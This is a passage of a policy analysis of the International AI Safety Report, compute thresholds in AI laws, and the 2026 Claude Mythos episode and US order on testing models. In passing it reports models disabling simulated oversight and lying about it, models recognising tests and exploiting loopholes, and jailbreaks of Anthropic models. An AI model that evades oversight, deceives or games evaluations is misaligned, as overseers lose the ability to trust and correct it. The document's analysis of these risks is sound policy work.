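The summary also sounds more certain than the chapter. The chapter describes laboratory cases in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to say whether such abilities will become a real danger. The summary states flatly that current systems "lack the capabilities". Its next sentence weakens that claim by adding that models increasingly recognise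 tests and find loopholes in them, so evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities. The chapter at least includes some of the underlying evidence, such as models' failure to pass the identity checks they would need to rent cloud computers, so readers can judge for themselves how much the testing problems matter.

A figure about software shows the opposite tendency. According to the report's opening list of developments, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. According to the press release, they could complete some that take "multiple hours". Both statements fit a study described in the report, in which models completed tasks of 20 to 30 minutes at an 80% success rate and tasks of two and a half hours at a 50% success rate. The press release gives no success rate, so readers can't tell from it alone that models failed at the longer tasks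 half the time.

Outside coverage further changed the report's message. Bengio and colleagues list measures that societies could take to withstand AI-related shocks, including stronger critical infrastructure and tools for detecting AI-generated content. *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a notice from the sustainable development think tank IISD, says the report "calls for" these measures. The state-owned newspaper China Daily correctly told its readers that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

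### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues wrote for officials who face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The dilemma arises because AI models gain new abilities within months, while researchers need much longer to learn how those abilities affect people. For example, an early law based only on the size of a model's initial training run would have missed part of the progress in 2025, which came increasingly from refining models after that run and letting them compute for longer before answering.

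Waiting for conclusive evidence that AI models help novices develop biological weapons can be unattractive, because the only such evidence might be an attack. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give this help, although they had not shown that the models would.

Deciding in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards can ease the dilemma. According to the second interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. These frameworks describe the tests and safeguards the companies intend to apply as their models become more capable. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though, and the company that writes a framework usually also decides whether a model's test results trigger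 a safeguard.

Bommasani argues for tying AI policy closely to evidence. If experts can say clearly what they agree on, governments can prioritize measures that are technically feasible and supported by research. He points to the IPCC, whose assessments informed the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements. He accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and proposes pursuing them more aggressively.

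In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They also argue that industries have used calls for better evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. They want the first AI rules to produce evidence by making it easier for governments and researchers to identify and study risks.

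The two positions are closer than they look. Under both, governments should actively look for evidence, and Casper and Bommasani both worked on the 2026 report. It is harder to agree on what to do while evidence is missing, because either regulators or companies must bear the burden of proof. A company can gain by withholding its data if the burden falls on regulators, and Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. But putting the burden on companies may require them to prove that a model is safe when no accepted test could show this. The report leaves governments to decide who should bear the burden.

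### What readers make of "likely"

Scientists' words for uncertainty cause a separate problem. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, published in 2014 by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, reports an experiment on how ordinary people understand these terms, with 10,792 participants in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range inside each sentence.

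People generally gave answers closer to 50% than the scientists intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" something more probable. Printing the numbers in the sentence brought their answers closer to the official meaning, and the pattern held across countries and languages. In an earlier experiment with 223 participants, Budescu and two co-authors found that people's readings also varied with their political ideology and beliefs about climate change.

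The participants were members of the public, and a minister's scientific adviser would probably do better. But the problem could be worse for AI, because the IPCC's readers misjudged words that had fixed definitions, while the chapter on loss of control uses words such as "plausible" without tying them to percentages. According to the chapter, some experts find such scenarios "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". Someone who fears human extinction might say this of a 1% chance, but an official who notices the word "likely" may assume the chance is well over half.

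The remedy that worked for climate is also harder to apply here, because there is no agreed probability of losing control of AI to print in the sentence. Bengio and colleagues could still show how far apart experts are, as they did on another question. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon compress six years' worth of progress into two, while generalists with a strong forecasting record gave 8%. Those two numbers are more useful to an official than a statement that experts disagree.

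### Which governments have taken it up

Britain provides part of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and the Indian government included the report in the summit it hosted that February. Australia's industry department put the report on its website and named the country's panel member. These actions show that governments find the report respectable, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone changed a policy because of it.

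The United States did not back the second edition. The 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce, but Bengio said American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and declined to sign the final version. The department did not explain the decision when a journalist asked. American scientists and companies still took part, so the report lost little expertise. The loss is mainly diplomatic, because a Chinese negotiator who quotes the report can no longer add that the American government backed it.

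On 13 May 2026, the day President Trump's visit to China began, a Chinese think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), published an essay on how the two countries could coexist. According to the English summary in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that general-purpose AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks has become a global issue. It gave Anthropic's Mythos model, which came out after the report, as an example. It warned that a loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social security problems, and concluded that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world towards an effective system of governance.

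The first part of that argument is consistent with the International AI Safety Report, but the conclusion is CICIR's own, since Bengio and colleagues take no position on who should lead. CICIR used the report as a neutral source for its premise. China had a nominee on the report's panel, which probably made this easier, because CICIR could cite an international document with Chinese involvement rather than an American one. The essay does not state government policy, but it shows that the report's account of AI risk had reached Chinese foreign-policy specialists when the two presidents were about to discuss AI.

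### Two neighbouring documents

Scientists from China and the West also meet to write joint statements, and one of these meetings now produces something close to a research plan. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July, after a conference that Singapore organised in May. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, Chinese companies that the International AI Safety Report lacked.

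The contributors describe their text as a complement to that report, about what scientists should study next. They want tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and ways to check an AI system that supervises other AI systems. A new companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people should be able to interrupt them. Rival companies and countries can probably agree on such a list more easily than on the size of the danger, because, the contributors believe, competitors lose little or nothing by sharing this research. They also link each research area to a policy field, such as child safety or cyber misuse, which saves officials some work. But they concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so the obstacle in those cases was developers' incentives rather than a lack of scientific knowledge.

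The Singapore text is blunter about loss of control than the summary that ministers received in February. It describes models' ability to undermine control as already a major challenge to safety testing and an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios. Its contributors had several more months of evidence and were arguing for research funding, which could explain the stronger wording.

The United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has the widest membership and subject matter. Its scientists come from all five UN regions, and its *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven fields, including the economy, human rights and children's safety. The report was ready in time for a meeting in Geneva a few days later. The UN invited all 193 member states to that meeting, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*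 (2026). In the panel's version of the evidence dilemma, it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This version includes the risk of waiting but omits the risk of acting too soon, so it supports early regulation more than Bengio's original did.

China's official news agency, Xinhua, covered the release. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". The quote covers both loss of control and misuse, and Xinhua did not soften it. The executive summary is available in Chinese, but the panel put the full report on its website only in English and French, so anyone who relies on the Chinese version gets the conclusions without most of the evidence.

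The groups of scientists behind the three documents overlap a good deal, which an official who receives all three may not realize. Bengio chairs the first, helped to steer the second and co-chairs the third, and Casper worked on both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore text. The documents' agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among independent groups would be.

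### Slow and cautious

Critics of documents like these complain that they are out of date on arrival and contain only what everyone can accept. The report's own leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that a single annual report could not keep up, and they began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025), covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, a month later, covered safeguards. The UN panel similarly plans to publish briefs on fast-moving subjects before its next annual report in 2027.

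Such updates shorten the delay but cannot remove it. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's long test runs had already weakened one of the February edition's reasons for thinking that existing systems could not escape control. An official who wants to know about this month's model still has to ask a government testing institute or the developer.

Publishing more often does not make the report less cautious, because its caution comes from the decision to make no recommendations. Bengio is less restrained in person and has given advice that the report does not. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published with the second edition, he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that slow progress on managing risk left the next step to policymakers. Speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, he added that countries had a rational interest in an international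 agreement.

The report's restraint makes it usable by people who want different policies. In the House of Lords, Hunt cited it to support an international moratorium on superintelligence, and three months later CICIR cited it to support a system of governance led by China and the United States. If the report had recommended either policy, supporters of the other would have found it much harder to quote.

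## Training compute as a legal measure of risk

Anyone drafting a law on frontier AI has to decide which models it covers, and the International AI Safety Report leaves that decision to them. Between 2023 and 2025, officials in Washington, Brussels and California all chose to use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. Models trained with more of it had generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm.

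Compute also has practical advantages, which Heim and Koessler (2024) set out in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A regulator can quantify it, check it and learn it early, whereas a model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the EU's legislators expected developers to know in advance that they would cross a threshold, because developers reserve chips long before a big training run.

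### Counting the operations

Engineers approximate the number of operations needed to train a language model with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

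Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with one trillion parameters, trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ operations. If 20,000 chips each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 116 days. An auditor who knows the number of chips and the dates can check a developer's figure this way. The formula covers only the initial training run, so any later training has to be added.

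Taha Research Platform's *Scaling Laws as Governance Clocks* links the formula to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. The 2020 paper also found that language models' prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as compute grows. That pattern was a large part of the case for treating compute as a measure of capability.

People who explain the unit often get it wrong. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, defines it as operations "per second". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection makes the same mistake in *SB 53* (2025) when it describes an earlier bill. Operations per second measure a computer's speed, whereas the laws count the total operations used in training. A machine that performed 10²⁶ operations per second would finish the training run above in one second.

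### Three laws and their thresholds

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developers report their training activities, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", so its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers |
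| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Developers publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue also publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |

None of these laws forbids training or releasing a model above the threshold, which is in line with the research. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler likewise propose using compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

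A threshold of 10²⁵ covers many more models than one of 10²⁶. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more above 10²⁵. On those figures, the EU's strictest duties would apply to about eighteen models and California's to three. But Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets California's threshold. Compute is easy to audit with access to a developer's records, but developers usually keep their totals secret, so outsiders have to estimate them.

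### From research to statute

Researchers such as Markus Anderljung were discussing compute as a basis for regulation in 2023, before President Biden's executive order that October set an official threshold. According to CSIS, that threshold became a benchmark for EU negotiators, who were working on their own rules for frontier models at about the same time, and it remains the reference point for most American state AI bills.

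Many of the same people worked on several of these texts. Bengio supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Bommasani worked on the same code and co-wrote the report behind SB 53, which Wiener also sponsored. The figure 10²⁶ therefore recurs in American bills mostly because legislatures borrowed it, rather than each working out for itself where danger begins.

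Policymakers adopted the number more readily than the researchers' reservations about it. Heim and Koessler, writing after the order, wanted regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. SB 1047 partly did this. It paired 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, and from 2027 a new state body would have set the number of operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so.

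SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same weakness. An earlier version let the state's attorney general change the law's scope by regulation. To satisfy opponents, legislators removed that power and excluded every model below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

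The compute threshold has a different legal role in California than in Europe. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so SB 53 does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, regardless of its capabilities.

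### More capability from less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability to compare models released years apart. They estimated that training efficiency was rising about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The computation needed would fall below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's after about 15 months.

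*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate that put the gain at about threefold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to train the capability would fall below the EU's threshold in about 25 months, so even the slower rate gives a legislature little time. Both figures are averages, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

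If the United States and China agreed to limit training, inspectors could count chips far more easily than they could judge a model's abilities. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that they would have to monitor a growing share of the world's computing to detect training to a given level of capability. On the sixfold estimate, a run that reaches that level three years later would use 1/216 as much compute as the original.

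In December 2026, Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them with far fewer. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 covered his post in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A second IT之家 report, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders generally overestimated the company's compute. SB 53 does not require a transparency report on a model below its threshold, even if the developer's other models are above it.

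A model trained with more compute can be less capable than one trained with less. Kaplan scored OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 137 and its o3 at 149 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. Yet GPT-4.5 is on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and o3 is not. If Epoch's estimates are right, the threshold in California's SB 53 covers GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. OpenAI had improved o3 through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. SB 53 counts the compute used for this, but a count of operations cannot measure how much capability each one adds.

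McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026 outside regulation. A lower threshold might not have changed much, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers therefore need not report a break-in under that clause if nobody is hurt.

### Too many models and too few

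Efficiency gains let capable models fall below a compute threshold, but more models exceed it as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

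Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. The European Commission describes 10²⁵ as a way to capture the most advanced models of the moment. A threshold with that purpose has to rise as the leading models grow. But a legislator who wants to cover every model that could help someone make a biological weapon has to lower it, because such a model is still dangerous after a better one comes out. The two purposes covered the same models in 2023, when few developers had reached either threshold, but they now cover different ones.

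This may explain why 10²⁵ seems out of date in Brussels but an improvement in America. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold because tens of models would soon exceed it. Two months later, Anthropic (2026) proposed 10²⁵ for a US federal law. It had backed SB 53 and, according to McCandlish, had regarded 10²⁶ as a starting point. He thought the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

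Anthropic would limit the rules to large companies to avoid overwhelming the regulator. To be covered, a developer would also need more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything, whereas SB 53's heavier duties would not. But the rules would still not cover a small company with an efficient and dangerous model.

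### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly answer that a first filter doesn't have to be accurate, because testing a harmless model and writing a report on it is a tolerable burden for the developer. This defence is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody is obliged to examine and which become more common as efficiency rises. The EU can designate such a model if someone notices it, while California has to change its law first.

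Regulators can easily check a company's size from its accounts, and a size threshold spares start-ups. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, also relies on company size. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill's full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. However, size measures which companies can afford to comply and is a poor guide to how dangerous a given model is.

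A threshold based on the cost of a single training run goes out of date even faster than one based on compute, because each operation also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability from $100 million to about $210,000 in three years.

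Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, and the US order of June 2026 on testing uses a classified one. But a developer can't run them until it has at least a partly trained model, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Legislators would also have to decide which abilities count and what score is too high.

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pre-training loss as a measure somewhere between compute and capability. It shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training run. A more efficient training method lowers the loss without adding compute, so the measure would reflect progress that a count of operations misses. Kaplan objected that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares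 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in training data and in how models divide up text make it hard to compare losses across companies.

IT之家 reports that Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability benchmarks on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. A regulator would learn much more from these checks than from a count of operations, but they require expert staff and the developer's cooperation, so a simpler rule still has to determine which companies they apply to.

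### Changing the number

Biden's order required the Commerce Department to define the covered models and keep the definition up to date, with 10²⁶ as an interim figure. President Trump revoked the order before the department had changed the figure.

In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold in the official text was still 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026, days before the Commission's powers to enforce the rules took effect.

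California's procedure is slower because only the legislature can change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and could also recommend clearer wording. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and any later modifications, but Lawfare points out that it is unclear whether a company that adapts someone else's model must include the original developer's compute. If it must, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting the Chinese model Qwen for customer service, but if not, companies could deploy models close to the frontier with little oversight.

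The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider: whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Much the same qualities made compute attractive as a measure, so the department may find it easier to propose a lower compute threshold than a different kind of test.

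## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 US order on testing AI models

Laws came to measure AI models by compute partly because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. But in 2026 the abilities of one finished model changed American federal policy within eight weeks. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order on AI and favoured a hands-off approach, signed an order inviting developers to let security agencies test such models before release.

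### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could then repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable.

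This finding was unusually easy to explain. The engineers responsible for the software could check the flaws, and had already fixed the ones that Anthropic described in detail, so officials didn't have to accept a theory about future AI. For many other flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that kept the details secret but would later prove what it had known. Anyone in charge of a bank or a power grid could see the consequence. Anthropic also used language that the administration liked, writing that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

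Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell soon called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. Reactions in Congress were more varied. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on California congressman Dave Min's website, describes a House roundtable held nine days after the announcement. Many members worried about Mythos, and Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Others asked about fake pornography, energy use and how a district could attract AI companies.

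### Two briefings in one week

Later that spring, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their new cyber-capable models and what the models meant for critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Both companies were also working to get federal agencies access to the models.

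Earlier the same week, members of the committee had attended a closed demonstration of jailbroken models, which are models manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. They saw how these could help a person plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and wanted guardrails to keep children safe. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, was struck that most of what he saw was easy to obtain, and said Congress was "light years behind".

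The members of Congress who spoke to reporters were reacting to models already in circulation, and to violence rather than hacking. The briefing on the new cyber models went to their staff, so these events don't show that Mythos frightened Congress into action. A live demonstration proves that a model can give a dangerous answer, but viewers can't tell from it how often the safeguards fail or how much the answer adds to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

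### From a mandatory draft to a voluntary order

The White House had meanwhile begun drafting an order. An early draft would have made government vetting compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later version was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China.

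David Sacks, an investor who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, was reportedly instrumental in that decision. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that he dropped his opposition once the White House cut the 90 days to 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes Sacks calling the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. He added that officials meant the order to cover only models that mark a leap in cyber ability, such as Mythos, not each new version of an existing model.

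So Mythos led the president to consider pre-release testing, but industry largely determined how much testing there would be. The order came quickly partly because a president can sign one alone, whereas the Center for AI Policy, which held 406 congressional meetings, needed a majority in both chambers to get a law passed. Mythos did not lead to a statute in those eight weeks either.

### How the order works

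The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Security agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
2. They fix a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
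3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The test depends on what a model can do, whereas California and the EU use compute thresholds. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

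Many news reports misdescribed the fourth step. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an NPR story, reported that the government would test models up to 30 days before their release to the public, and CBN's account was similar. In the order, the 30 days come before release to partners, which may happen weeks or months before public release. Mythos Preview went to partners but not to the public, so under the rule as the press described it, the government would have had no time to test it.

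| Body | Usual work | Role in the testing process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | Electronic intelligence and the security of military and intelligence networks | Helps build the benchmark and framework, and its director designates models |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Protecting civilian government networks and infrastructure | Helps build both, and advises on designations |
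| Treasury | Public finance and the financial system | Helps build both |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinating cyber policy from the White House | Advises on both, and on designations |
| Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent institute | Standards and measurement | Advises on both, but the order does not list it among the advisers on designations |

The order does not name CAISI, the government's main tester of frontier models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. Other sections of the order direct agencies to strengthen their own defences and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

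### Eighteen days without Fable

At the start of June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to another 150 organisations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which to its knowledge no developer had yet built. On 9 June it released a new model, Mythos 5, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, it released Fable 5, a new model of the same class with added safeguards, to everyone.

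Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of the company's own foreign employees. The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for all its customers.

According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon had sent the administration a report on a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried that China could use it. Anthropic's account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) differs. The government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that the jailbreak concerned Fable 5. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.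 Its testers, who included the US government and the British institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal way around them.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays an official's explanation to Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. That reason is coherent, since even a narrow jailbreak could matter if federal networks still had flaws that a Mythos-class model could find, and Anthropic's own statement about missing safeguards was only days old. But if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, removing Fable protected very little. Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence the government withheld.

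*US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) records that Commerce lifted the export controls on 30 June. It also describes the dispute that made many people doubt the official reason for the controls. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Allies of the administration denied that this dispute had influenced the export controls.

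### Is a voluntary test a licence?

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making such government vetting "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Critics with different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. The conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the two June episodes confirmed a prediction its author made when Trump signed the order. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

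The order does not by itself create compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the administration would have needed a statute to do that, and the order invokes none. The government instead used export-control law to coerce, because the Commerce Department could apply it at once. Still, a developer that resists a request now knows that the government has removed a competitor's model from sale, so its legal right to refuse protects it less. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts.

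### The framework nobody can read

The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and presented it to companies privately. An official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its terms in September. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But in November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

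The government has a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Asia Society explains that published thresholds could reveal what American agencies know about attacking and defending networks. If developers had seen the tests, they could also train a model to do well or badly on them, which would make the scores useless. Companies need confidentiality too, since they are handing over unreleased products.

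None of this is much reason to hide the procedure. The government could say who makes each decision, how a company can contest one and what happens if testers need more than 30 days, without disclosing any test questions. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second point matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models.

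Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, generally welcomed the order, but told CBN that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use it against companies it was fighting. There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused the power, but the present arrangement would probably keep any misuse hidden.

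### A cyber finding goes to cyber agencies

The order refers throughout to cyber capabilities and cybersecurity, and never mentions biological weapons or loss of control. Its text would give the NSA director no grounds to designate a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking. The only provision on prosecution concerns misuse, specifically by people who use AI to break into computers.

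This narrowing happened because officials learned of the risk when Anthropic showed a cyber ability, which gave those already working on cyber defence the best claim to respond. Asia Society reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, tried hard to lead on frontier AI and played a large part in drafting the order. It also warns that a process designed for cyber defence may miss other dangers, including biological ones and autonomous behaviour.

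A narrow order was probably the only kind possible in June, because Trump had already balked at a version with a longer review. The White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and it considered such oversight a threat to free speech and innovation. Cyber ability also matters for loss of control, because a model that can break into other computers has more ways to escape supervision. But a test of ability doesn't show whether a model will exceed its instructions.

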